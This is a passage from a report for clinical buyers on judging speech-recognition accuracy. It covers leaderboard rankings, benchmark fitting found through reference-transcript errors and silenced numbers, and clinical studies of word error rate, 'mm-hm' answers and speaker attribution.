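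Commercial systems had a much larger lead on long recordings. In March, four commercial systems took the top four places, and the best was 2.4 points ahead of the best open model. But Google's Chirp, also a commercial system, scored 13.0%, behind seven of the open models in the published table.

Srivastav and colleagues suggest that commercial developers may have tuned their systems to this kind of material, but they say the exact reasons are not known. Other possible reasons they mention are how much audio a model can take in at once, how software cuts up a recording, and how hesitations and repetitions are treated. A badly placed cut can split a word or separate it from the sentence that would have made it recognizable. A commercial service includes software for cutting and joining, but someone who downloads an open model may have to supply it.

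How recordings are cut affects WER. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested several ways of dividing the same telephone conversations, and the WER of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B ranged from 7.4% to 8.3%. That 0.9-point range is less than half of the 2.4-point gap, so cutting alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two tracks also contain different recordings, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of subject and speaking style using the standings alone.

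The cause matters less to a clinic than the result. Consultations last for minutes and include hesitation, so the long track is the better guide, even though it includes earnings calls.

### How much a lead is worth

Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested how solid such rankings are. For the Open ASR Leaderboard, Oh took the top 20 models of 30 October 2025, which form 190 pairs, and applied three checks to the model with the better average in each pair:

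- Is its lead more than negligible compared with how much the lead varies between datasets?
- Does it win on at least five of the eight datasets?
- Does it stay ahead whichever single dataset is removed?

In 46% of the pairs, the leading model failed at least one check. In 32%, removing one dataset erased the lead. First and second place were only 0.11 points apart.

A stricter significance test found a reliable difference in only 9% of the pairs. This doesn't show that the other 91% are evenly matched, because the test treats each dataset as one observation, and with eight observations it can miss real differences.

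Small changes in scoring can also shift WERs by more than the gap between the top models. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* followed the leaderboard's rules but added one more text normalization step, which lowered WERs by 0.8 to 1.1 points. In March, the leaderboard's top ten models were within 0.63 points of each other. The extra step lowered every model's WER by a similar amount, so it wouldn't have changed their order much, but comparing scores from that test with leaderboard scores would be misleading.

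The version of a model inside a product may differ from the one on the leaderboard, because developers often compress models to run on phones or cheap computers. The full-precision version of Moonshine Tiny, a very small model, has a WER of 12.0% on the leaderboard, but *Earlybird* (2026) reports 14.4% for the official software that runs the model. That difference of 2.4 percentage points is larger than the one between Whisper Large v3 and the first-place model in March.

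Two models can have the same WER but differ in how accurately they transcribe important details. In December 2026, the leaderboard added a test of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports that Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10% on this test, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%, a difference of about 126 values. In March, Parakeet had been more than a point ahead of Whisper on the short English average.

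This column tests values such as file paths rather than doses, and an LLM decides whether each value is recoverable from the transcript. But a clinic also needs exact values, and this column comes closer than the average to measuring whether a transcript preserves them.

### Two other rankings

*FFASR* (2026) describes a leaderboard for far-field speech, which is recorded at a distance from the microphone. Its designers simulate room acoustics and average the WER over four conditions: close speech and three levels of background noise. This test is closer than an audiobook to a recording made by a phone on a doctor's desk, but its acoustics are simulated rather than recorded in a clinic.

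Developers submit the name of a model and the leaderboard runs it on its own computers, so they never receive the test recordings. This makes it harder to train a model on the test, but it also excludes every service that runs only on its owner's servers, because testing one would mean sending the recordings to another company. This rules out the commercial systems that led the Open ASR Leaderboard's long track in March. *FFASR* warns that a different choice of conditions would generally change the ranking.

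Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate index that includes commercial services. In September 2026, StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR ranked first for finished recordings, as opposed to live speech, with a WER of 1.7% (24/7 Wall St., *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot*, 2026). This doesn't show that it is more accurate than a model with 4.39% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, because the two scores come from different tests. Artificial Analysis also compares accuracy with delay, which helps someone choosing an engine for a telephone agent.

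### Reading the table as a clinical buyer

1. Ask the vendor which engine the product uses, in which version, and whether it is compressed. Without an answer, no row of the leaderboard can be matched to the product.
2. Start with the long English track. Look at the scores on the separate datasets if they are available, and give the interviews more weight than the earnings calls or TED talks.
3. On the short English track, sort by AMI and then by the column called VoiceCodeBench Entity Match. Hugging Face also lets users remove datasets from the average, and a column called "Rank Δ" shows how far each model then moves. A model that drops sharply without the audiobooks and speeches is a poor candidate for a consulting room.
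4. Ignore the LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM, VoxPopuli and SPGISpeech columns, and the overall rank. Ignore RTFx too, unless the clinic will run the engine on its own computers.
5. Don't compare scores from different dates unless the datasets and scoring rules are the same.
6. Treat a difference of less than one point as a tie. This is a rule of thumb, not a statistical threshold. A larger difference also means little if it disappears when one dataset is removed.
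7. Use what remains to choose three or four engines to test on consultations. An engine that is five points worse on both AMI and the long track can probably be left out, but the order of the others should depend on the clinic's own recordings.

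## Checking for models fitted to the benchmark

Anyone can download the recordings and reference transcripts of a public benchmark, so a model can learn the benchmark's peculiarities as well as how to transcribe speech. Benchmark optimization, or "benchmaxxing", is a gain in score that comes from matching those peculiarities rather than from transcribing better, and it can happen without anyone cheating.

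### Three ways to fit a test

The most direct way to fit a model to a benchmark is to train it on the test set. Akeret (2026) did this deliberately in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, using a test in which models write Swiss German speech as Standard German. Training on the test recordings lowered Whisper's WER on a sample of them from 25.7% to 13.9%. Training on 1,367 hours of other Swiss German speech lowered WER on the whole test by only about three points. Because the task is partly translation, each sentence has many correct wordings, so memorizing the reference probably helps more than it would in ordinary transcription.

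Sometimes a test's text leaks into training data without its audio. Many newer ASR systems contain an LLM, and Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, 2025) found nearly two-thirds of LibriSpeech's evaluation sentences in the Pile, a text collection used to train LLMs. They built speech recognizers on LLMs that had or hadn't been trained on the books those sentences come from. Training on the books raised the probability assigned to the test sentences but barely changed the error rates.

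A developer can also train on data that closely resembles the test. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) describes a version of Whisper trained further on 997 hours of Turkish speech, chosen to resemble the public tests on a Turkish leaderboard. The model ranked first on one of those tests with an error rate of 9.0%, against 11.9% for the best unmodified model. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, its error rate was 12.8%, worse than the 11.9% of the model it was built from. On private medical recordings, it only matched the best unmodified model.

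The third way to fit a benchmark is to learn its transcription conventions, such as whether to write "Mr" or "Mister". A model trained without the test data had a WER of 25.6%, and Akeret estimates that nearly half of this came from correct wordings that differed from the reference. A model that has learned the reference's style avoids many of those errors without recognizing speech any better. Learning a style can be useful in a product, since a clinic may want doses written in a particular way, but the clinic's conventions are unlikely to match the benchmark's.

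### Errors in the reference transcripts

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a company that sells voice AI, tested 11 open models for signs of fitting to benchmarks. Their three tests all use cases where the audio doesn't determine what the reference transcript says. A model that keeps matching the reference in such cases must be using something other than the audible words.

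One test uses mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, the set of European Parliament speeches on the Open ASR Leaderboard. In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you". *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a companion article that Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird wrote with Hugging Face, reports that six of the 11 models also left it out.

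The Hume team looked for such mistakes in bulk using a panel of four models that are good at matching the sounds of speech. The panel flagged an error wherever all four made the same correction to the reference. When a panel member was being tested, the other three flagged errors without it. The panel flagged 1,113 errors, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human corrections of a subset included 93% of the flagged errors.

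The table shows how often each model reproduced the mistake in the reference instead of what the speaker said. The last column uses European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended.

| Model | VoxPopuli errors flagged by the panel | VoxPopuli errors found by people | Errors in fresh recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 41% | 15% |
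| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi Audio 7B | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The top six models in the table also have the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. They reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged errors, while no model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%. The rates are higher for errors found by people, probably because the panel can flag only mistakes that several models avoided. The models rank in almost the same order for both sets of errors.

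These percentages overstate the effect on a leaderboard average. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that reproduces 30% of those errors instead of 2% improves its VoxPopuli score by about 0.8 points. That would improve its March average, which covers eight datasets, by 0.1 points, enough to swap first and second place but only a small part of Cohere's two-point lead over Whisper. The true effect could be larger, since the panel missed some errors and the other datasets may have similar problems.

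### Silenced numbers

In another test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced every mention of a number in a clip, plus 0.12 seconds on either side, and checked whether the model still wrote the number. On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, some of the models with the best benchmark scores wrote the missing number 30% to 40% of the time.

A correct number isn't always a sign of fitting, because a model may be able to guess it from the surrounding words. The team therefore looked at the VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to predict from text alone. If models were guessing from the wording, they should have done worse on these. Instead, Cohere's success rate rose from 27% to 36%, and Canary Qwen's from 14% to 24%. Moonshine recovered none of the harder numbers. There were only 62 of these, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

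Models can also reproduce wrong numbers from the reference transcript. A speaker discussing the European budget says "one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference transcript has "1 amendments". Four of the models, including Cohere and Parakeet, output "1" or "one". An error of that size in a dose would be dangerous, but this error on a benchmark recording doesn't show that the same models shorten numbers in a clinic.

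### Spellings that sound alike

The last test uses words that can be written in two ways. Some LibriSpeech references have "anyone" and others have the old-fashioned "any one", which sounds the same. A model that always uses one spelling will match one group and miss the other, and a model that picks at random will match about half of each.

Lebryk and colleagues calculated how often each model matched each of the two spellings and took the lower rate. A model that always uses the same spelling scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can't reliably exceed 50%. Eight of the 11 models exceeded 50%, so something in the recordings was helping them choose the expected spelling.

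Six models also did significantly better than 50% at switching between "Mr" for VoxPopuli and "Mister" for LibriSpeech, and some were right about 90% of the time. This shows that the models can distinguish the two datasets, but it doesn't affect their leaderboard scores, because Whisper's normalizer converts "Mr" to "mister" before scoring. Writing "any one" does affect the score, because the normalizer leaves it as two words.

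### Fresh recordings and cloned voices

Some models could produce these results without having been fitted to the benchmark, perhaps because they always drop polite openings or are good at guessing. The new parliamentary recordings test this because they contain the same kinds of speech and transcription error, but no model could have trained on them.

On those recordings, the difference between the two groups of models nearly disappears. The six models that had reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged errors in VoxPopuli reproduced 12% to 19% here, and the other five reproduced 7% to 14%. Phi-4 is an exception, with 19% on both sets. The remaining matches may be ordinary mistakes or habits that suit parliamentary transcripts in general.

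Lebryk and colleagues also used synthetic speech to change the voice while keeping the words the same. In the "Thank you, Mr President" example:

- Six models dropped "Thank you" from the original recording.
- Five dropped it when a clone of the same speaker's voice said the sentence.
- One dropped it when the voice was a clone of a speaker from the fresh recordings.
- None dropped it when the voice was a generic synthetic one.

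For silenced numbers, the team measured how much the remaining sound raised the probability of the missing number:

audio lift = [log P(number | clip with the number silenced) − log P(number | completely silent clip)] / characters in the number

Both probabilities are conditioned on the surrounding text, which removes most of what a model could guess from the wording. Cohere's average lift was 1.52 on the real recordings and 0.54 when a generic voice read the same sentences. For a four-character number, that difference makes the missing number roughly 50 times as probable. Whisper's lift was higher with the generic voice, so poor synthetic speech is unlikely to explain the drop in Cohere's lift.

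Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip had a similar effect. Cohere then reproduced 6% of the flagged errors instead of 30%, and Higgs 3% instead of 21%. Granite hardly changed. Adding VoxPopuli audio to cloned speech from the fresh speakers raised the share of errors that five of the models reproduced by 4 to 10 percentage points. These models seem to respond to the sound of the benchmark, such as its voices and acoustics, and to transcribe more faithfully without it.

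Nobody yet knows how training produces this behaviour. Leaked text can't be the whole explanation, because changing the voice affects the behaviour even when the words stay the same. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in its training set, but models didn't reproduce more errors for those speakers. Most of the models with high rates of this behaviour had trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR, with a low rate, had trained on 40 million. This is only a correlation across a few models, and developers disclose too little about their training data for anyone to test it properly.

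### What this means for real use

The study shows that some scores on VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech overstate the models' accuracy, but not that those models are bad at transcribing consultations. Cohere's model may be fitted to VoxPopuli and still be more accurate than Whisper in a clinic, since Whisper's low rate of reproduced errors doesn't measure how well it handles mumbling or drug names. Lebryk and colleagues didn't test medical recordings or commercial services, so a buyer can't assume that a closed product hasn't been fitted to a benchmark.

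Fitting can do real harm, as it did with the Turkish model, but that model had extra training on a narrow range of recordings. The Hume results suggest that a large model can learn behaviour specific to a benchmark that stays mostly separate from its ordinary transcription. A high rate of reproduced errors is therefore a reason to ignore a model's score on that dataset, but not to reject the model.

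Hume has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells voice AI and runs a competing benchmark with unpublished test recordings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) presents that benchmark and an early version of these tests. But none of the 11 models is Hume's, and the team has published its code and the models' outputs, so other researchers can check the results.

### Corrected transcripts and private recordings

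One response is to correct the references. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes a version of VoxPopuli that its staff corrected by hand in February. WERs fell by an average of 3.5 points on the corrected version, and Whisper Large v3's fell by 5.1. Only Google's Chirp 2 got worse, by 1.4 points. It may have been matching errors in the old references, but a system that removes repeated words would also score worse, because the corrected version keeps them.

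Artificial Analysis also removed distant-microphone recordings of the AMI meetings from its index because the transcripts had so many errors that correcting them would have required many judgement calls. This is a good reason not to give much weight to small differences in the leaderboard's AMI column.

Corrected transcripts are still public, so a future model can learn them too. Half of Artificial Analysis' index therefore comes from recordings the company doesn't publish, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. They are about 250 minutes of people reading prompts aloud, including some on healthcare, so they test unseen speech but not natural conversation.

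The Open ASR Leaderboard added its own private test sets on 6 May 2026. Two data suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI, provided 11 sets with almost 30 hours of English:

| Accent | Read aloud | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.9 hours | 12.1 hours |
| British | 2.4 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Indian | 1.0 hour | 1.4 hours |
| Canadian | 1.5 hours | none |
| Australian | 1.4 hours | none |

Developers submit a model, and Hugging Face runs it on the private recordings. The leaderboard shows an overall average and separate averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. It leaves out the scores for individual sets so that developers can't use them to tune a model to one supplier or accent. A buyer therefore can't tell from the average for other accents how a model handles, say, Indian English.

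The rankings on private and public data differed from the start. Appen (2026) lists Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, AssemblyAI's Universal 3 Pro and Zoom's Scribe v1 as the top three on the private sets in May, with WERs of 8.5% to 9.1%. The first two weren't in the public top five, which included the Granite, Cohere and Canary models that reproduced many of VoxPopuli's errors. This difference is consistent with the Hume results, but it doesn't prove that models were fitted to the benchmark, because the private sets also contain much more conversation.

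In a comment on the announcement, speech researcher Wei Chu objected that both suppliers also sell training data to ASR developers. A developer who buys from them could get recordings that closely resemble the test. Hugging Face has asked the suppliers not to give the test recordings to clients, but accepts that similar data could still help. It weights the two suppliers equally in the overall private average to limit the advantage of buying from one of them, though a developer could still buy from both. Because of the same risk, it leaves the private sets out of the leaderboard's default average, but users can switch them on.

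After the Hume study, the leaderboard gained a tab called "Benchmark fitting". It shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's reference errors and how well it switches spellings across the public datasets. It doesn't include the silenced-number test. A buyer can use the tab to decide which public scores to discount, but a low rate only rules out the kinds of fitting the tab measures.

### Checks on a hospital's own recordings

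A hospital has something that most benchmark developers lack, which is a supply of new recordings that have never been public. The simplest check is to run the shortlisted systems on some of these and compare the ranking with the public one. Here is an invented example:

| | Public benchmark | Hospital recordings |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 5.5% | 19% |
| System B | 7.0% | 15% |

Both systems do worse on the hospital's recordings, as almost any system would, but A also loses its lead, which is a warning sign. A may have been optimized for the benchmark, or it may handle noise and conversation poorly. In either case, B is the better choice if the difference between them is larger than the statistical uncertainty.

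The recordings should be newer than the version of the system being tested, and the vendor shouldn't have had access to them before. If the vendor offers to adapt its system to the hospital, the hospital should withhold all data from some clinicians and clinics, then test both the original and the adapted system on their recordings. Gündüz had built a test from the same sources as the training data, and it hid the problem by ranking a later adapted model ahead of the unmodified ones. *Preserving Pretrained Expert Routing for Paralinguistic-Aware ASR* (2026) reports a similar effect for a system that also transcribes sounds such as yawns. On a scale where higher is better, the system scored 78.5 on recordings held back from its training sources but 49.8 on the organizers' unseen audio.

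The silenced-number test is also easy to adapt:

1. Ask staff to act out consultations that mention doses, dates and test results. Include some unusual values that nobody could guess from the context.
2. Make a copy of each recording and silence every mention of the chosen number, with a short margin on both sides.
3. Run both versions through the system. Count how often it writes the original number, a different number or no number.

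If the system often writes the unusual values correctly, the silencing probably left some of the sound in the recording. If it writes common doses that nobody can hear, it is guessing. Guessing on new recordings isn't evidence of benchmark optimization, since there is no published transcript to match, but a clinic needs to know about it. The hospital can check for fitting by repeating the test on LibriSpeech and seeing whether the system fills in far more numbers there.

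The panel method can help correct the hospital's reference transcripts. Wherever several ASR systems agree with each other but not with the reference, someone should listen to the recording again. Ideally, these systems should not be on the shortlist, because the corrections may favour the systems whose output prompted them. The panel will miss any error that the systems share with the transcriber, so a person should also check a random sample, and every drug name and dose.

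Finally, the recordings have to stay unseen if the hospital wants to use them again. The hospital will usually have to send the audio to a cloud service to test it, but the contract can forbid the vendor to keep the recordings or train on them. The hospital can also give vendors only an overall score, keep the reference transcripts to itself, and use some new recordings each time it repeats the test.

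## Testing on recordings of clinical conversations

The best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard's long recordings had a WER of 7.32% in March 2026. Researchers who test on medical conversations have reported WERs from under 3%, on acted consultations, to 75%, on recordings of home healthcare.

### Results since 2017

In *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (2017), Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained two kinds of model on about 14,000 hours of real visits recorded by a device in the clinic. They tested the models on 100 other visits, each with a different doctor who was not in the training data. The better model had a WER of 18.3%, but the test excluded some of the hardest speech because the team removed every turn of fewer than five words.

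Kodish-Wachs, Agassi and colleagues (2018) then tested eight existing engines on simulated medical conversations. *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* (Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues, 2019) reports the lowest WER as about 35%, and *The digital scribe in clinical practice* (van Buchem, Boosman and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest as 65%. The speakers sat in front of a microphone in a controlled room, so poor audio is unlikely to explain the high error rates. A likelier explanation is that these engines, unlike Chiu and colleagues' models, had not been trained on thousands of hours of consultations.

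Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, ran Google's commercial engine on 100 real therapy sessions from 23 American college counselling sites. The average WER was 25%, but single sessions ranged from 8% to 74%, so testing the engine on only one session could have given a misleading estimate of its accuracy.

Tran, Mangu and colleagues (2023) reported much lower rates in *Automatic speech recognition performance for digital scribes*, which compared two general-purpose engines with two tuned for medical conversation. All four had WERs between 8.8% and 10.5% on 36 primary care conversations recorded in what the team calls ideal conditions. The range is so narrow that readers can infer little about a product's WER from the word "medical" in its name.

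### What has improved

Tran, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-enacted 35 primary care visits for *Does Recording Hardware Matter for Clinical Speech Recognition?* and recorded them on five devices at once, including a smartphone, a laptop and a clip-on microphone. Six current engines had median WERs between 16.7% and 20.7%, about twice the rates in the 2023 study. Ordinary devices probably account for some of the increase, and the scoring may differ too, since the engines are unlikely to have become worse.

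A fairer test of progress is to run old and new engines on the same recordings, such as PriMock57, a public set of 57 acted consultations. Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) tested six engines on it in *PriMock57*, and Microsoft's Azure had the lowest error rate on the clinicians' speech, at 26.7%. Behling recently got 19.1% on the same clinicians with a small Whisper model. Different text normalization may explain part of the drop, but a small open model beating the best commercial service of 2022 by seven points probably reflects real progress.

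Other recent WERs on acted or undisclosed recordings are even lower. Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026) report some WERs under 3% on acted German consultations in *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*. Speechmatics reports in *The next generation of AI medical speech recognition is here* that its own engine has a WER of 7.27% on clinical test sets, but a buyer can't check that figure without the recordings.

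There is much less evidence of similar progress in real consulting rooms. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) used WhisperX, a transcription tool built on Whisper, on 1,108 real primary care visits. The WER was 45.2% when measured against manual transcripts of 92 visits. The researchers think this figure is inflated, partly because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about non-speech sounds, and partly because the audio was poor. The placeholders and notes are faults in the scoring, but poor audio would also cause errors in clinical use. Even if a third of the errors were false, the WER would still be about 30%. Alabbad and Alhoshan cite median WERs from 33% to 75% on real home-healthcare recordings, depending on the engine and patient group.

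| Study | Recordings | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 100 real visits, without short turns | 18.3% (better model) |
| Kodish-Wachs and colleagues | Simulated conversations, controlled room | about 35% to 65% |
| Miner and colleagues | 100 real therapy sessions | 25% |
| Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues | 57 acted telemedicine consultations | 30.9% to 48.9% |
| Tran, Mangu and colleagues | 36 conversations, ideal conditions | 8.8% to 10.5% |
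| Tran, Hu and colleagues | 35 re-enacted visits, five ordinary devices | 16.7% to 20.7% |
| *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* | 92 real primary care visits | 45.2% |

These studies used different engines, recordings and scoring rules, so the table can't be used to rank products. It does suggest that accuracy measured on acted or re-enacted speech is a poor predictor of accuracy in a real clinic.

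### Overlap, distance and short replies

When two people speak at once, a single microphone records their combined speech. Most ASR systems produce one line of text, so they either transcribe only one voice or mix the two. Chiu and colleagues noticed that one of their models tended to delete words where speakers overlapped. Patients often start to answer before the doctor has finished asking, so the transcript may omit an answer such as "no".

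Distance from the microphone weakens a speaker's voice but not the background noise. Sound energy falls with the square of the distance, so if a phone lies half a metre from the doctor and two metres from the patient, the patient's voice reaches it with (2 / 0.5)² = 16 times less energy than the doctor's, a difference of 12 decibels. If the ventilation is 20 decibels quieter than the doctor's voice at the phone, it is only 8 decibels quieter than the patient's. Echoes in a real room change these numbers and also blur the words.

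Quiroz and colleagues point out that seating and the physical examination both change the speakers' position relative to the microphone, and that speakers will seldom face it. The choice of device seems to matter less. In Tran, Hu and colleagues' tests, the five devices gave significantly different results, but the differences between engines were larger. Moving the phone closer to the patient would probably improve accuracy more than buying a better microphone.

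In a study by Chiu and colleagues, turns of less than a second caused a major portion of one model's errors. Their other model usually got very short turns such as "yeah" right, even when the audio was incomprehensible. It probably wrote "yeah" because that is the usual answer, so it may also write "yeah" when a patient has mumbled "nah".

That team removed turns of fewer than five words because the software had often extracted them badly from the recording. Doing so excludes replies such as "no, never" and "two a day" from the test. A buyer who sees a low WER should ask whether the tester dropped short turns.

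### "Mm-hm" and "uh-uh"

A WER calculated with Whisper's normalizer leaves out many mistakes in sounds such as "mm-hm". Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023) measured such mistakes directly in *Mm-hm, Uh-uh*. Two students, both native English speakers, read aloud transcripts of 36 real visits to five primary care providers in Michigan. They read in a sound studio, with a good microphone less than a metre away, and neither knew that the study was about sounds such as "mm-hm". The team then transcribed the recordings with the November 2021 versions of Google's and Amazon's engines for medical conversations.

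The transcripts contained 135,647 words, of which 3,284 were non-lexical sounds, or about 91 per visit. Most were hesitations or signs that someone was listening. Two coders went through the rest and found 76 that carried clinical information, 75 of them made by patients. An example is a patient's "uh-uh" when the doctor asks about other operations.

| Sound | Meaning | Times used | Google errors | Amazon errors |
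|---|---|---|---|---|
| mm-hm | yes | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| mm | yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| uh-huh | yes | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| uh-uh | no | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All | | 76 | 72 (94.7%) | 75 (98.7%) |

On ordinary words, the same engines had WERs of only 11.8% and 12.8%. One transcript omitted a patient's "mm-hm" in answer to whether their father had had lung cancer. Another rendered "mm-hm", in reply to a question about good vision, as "Is it".

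Google's 94.7% overstates how much meaning was lost, though. Tran, Latif and colleagues counted the meaning as lost in all 72 of Google's errors, but Google deleted only six of the 76 sounds and replaced the other 66 it got wrong. Amazon deleted 49, and nothing can recover those. Across the whole set of recordings, Google's most common replacement for "mm-hm" was "um-hum", which it wrote 733 times. That is just another spelling, and most readers would take it as a yes.

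Other spellings are more dangerous because they can hide whether the patient said yes or no. Google's system transcribed both "uh-huh" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) as "huh-uh", four times each. Among the 76 clinically relevant sounds, however, the team found none that had changed from yes to no or the reverse.

These errors barely affect WER. The 76 sounds make up 0.06% of the words, so getting every one wrong adds only 0.06 percentage points. Transcribing the sounds can even raise WER. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four engines on simulated ambulance calls. Google's engine had the highest WER, partly because it transcribed more sounds such as "uh-uh", but it was the most accurate overall on clinical details.

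Researchers often remove non-lexical sounds, such as "umm" and "uhh", before scoring. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues deleted these and similar fillers from both the reference transcript and the system's output. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) filtered out non-lexical tokens before comparing accuracy measures, which turned 20 of their 298 incorrectly transcribed utterances into perfect matches.

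Newer engines may do better than those of 2021, but a buyer should test this. Staff can record a few dozen yes-or-no questions with these sounds as answers, and someone can then mark each answer in the transcripts as yes, no or unclear. Marking the meaning avoids the spelling problem. Clinicians can also guard against transcription errors by saying the answer back ("So, no allergies"), as Tran, Latif and colleagues suggest.

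### Patients and clinicians

Several studies scored the two sides of the conversation separately:

| Engine and recordings | Clinicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues, one of their own models | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| Azure, PriMock57 | 26.7% | 35.8% |
| Google, PriMock57 | 28.5% | 33.4% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical, PriMock57 | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| NVIDIA Conformer, PriMock57 | 35.6% | 33.2% |
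| Google, therapy sessions (Miner and colleagues) | 26% | 25% |

Speech recognition is often, but not always, less accurate for patients than for clinicians. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the recording device was closer to the doctor, since the patients sounded softer and more distant. In PriMock57, the clinicians used laptops and the patients used mobile phones, so the equipment may again explain part of the gap. The patients also had a wider range of accents. Two of the six engines were more accurate on the patients' speech, which suggests that it was not harder to recognize in every respect.

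The therapy sessions show no significant difference. Those patients averaged 23 years old and talked more than their therapists, so their speech may have little in common with that of a breathless 80-year-old who answers in single words. The gap therefore seems to depend on the patient's health, the kind of conversation and the microphone, which a clinic can improve.

Testers should report word error rate (WER) separately for clinicians and patients. Clinicians spoke 60% of the words in PriMock57, so a pooled WER gives more weight to their speech, which matters less for the note because they already know what they said.

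### When the words are right and the speaker is wrong

A transcript also has to show who said what. The usual measure of diarization is the diarization error rate, which counts time instead of words:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong person) / total speech

Testers often leave a short stretch of audio around each change of speaker out of the scoring, because nobody can place the boundary exactly. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026) uses a tolerance of 250 milliseconds. This can exclude most of a reply as short as "no", so a low diarization error rate (DER) doesn't mean a system attributes short answers to the right speaker.

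A word-level rate of attribution errors is more useful for a medical record. Tran, Mangu and colleagues found that the four engines they tested attributed between 1.8% and 13.9% of words to the wrong speaker. The engines' WERs were less than two points apart, so someone choosing by WER alone could have picked an engine with almost eight times as many attribution errors as the best one.

The concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) combines both kinds of error in one figure. Software such as the MeetEval library calculates it like this:

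1. Join everything each person said in the reference into one text per person. Do the same for each speaker label in the system output.
2. Pair the labels with the people in every possible way, because "Speaker 1" could be anyone. If there are too few labels, add an empty text.
3. For each pairing, count the substitutions, deletions and insertions between the paired texts.
4. Take the pairing with the fewest errors and divide by the number of words in the reference.

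Suppose a patient has brought their daughter. The doctor asks about diabetes drugs, the patient says no, and the daughter adds that she takes insulin herself. The system gets every word right but mistakes the daughter for the patient:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference, doctor | do you take anything for diabetes |
| Reference, patient | no |
| Reference, daughter | I take insulin |
| Output, Speaker 1 | do you take anything for diabetes |
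| Output, Speaker 2 | no I take insulin |

The ordinary WER is 0%. But an LLM that takes Speaker 2 for the patient will probably write that the patient uses insulin.

The cpWER uses the pairing of speakers that gives the fewest errors. Here, Speaker 1 is paired with the doctor, and Speaker 2 can be paired with either the patient or the daughter. If Speaker 2 is paired with the patient, there are three extra words and the daughter's three words are missing, which makes six errors in ten words. If Speaker 2 is paired with the daughter, there is one extra word and the patient's "no" is missing, which makes two errors, so the cpWER is 20%. A misattributed word usually counts as two errors, a missing word for one speaker and an extra word for another.

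If a scribe swaps the doctor and patient labels throughout a conversation, the cpWER stays the same, because the calculation tries every pairing of speakers. A low cpWER can therefore hide a serious mistake. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, a separate model assigned these roles correctly 95% of the time when the speakers had been separated correctly. For a product that names the roles, the tester should also calculate the error rate using the product's own labels, without re-pairing them.

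Tests on group meetings suggest how hard it still is to attribute words to the right speaker. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports cpWERs on clean recordings of 33.6% for ElevenLabs, 47.2% for OpenAI and 55.1% for Deepgram. On CHiME-6, which consists of dinner party recordings, the rates were 44.3%, 71.5% and 88.9%, respectively. These figures include ordinary word errors as well as attribution errors. A consultation between two people should be easier than a group meeting, but a visit with a child, both parents and a nurse may not be.

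Some developers try to correct the speaker labels afterwards. *LLM-based speaker diarization correction* (2024) fine-tuned LLMs on phone conversations to do this and tested them on PriMock57. An LLM can often tell from the wording that a question about symptoms came from the doctor, but in the insulin example the text alone gives little indication of who was speaking.

### Real or acted consultations

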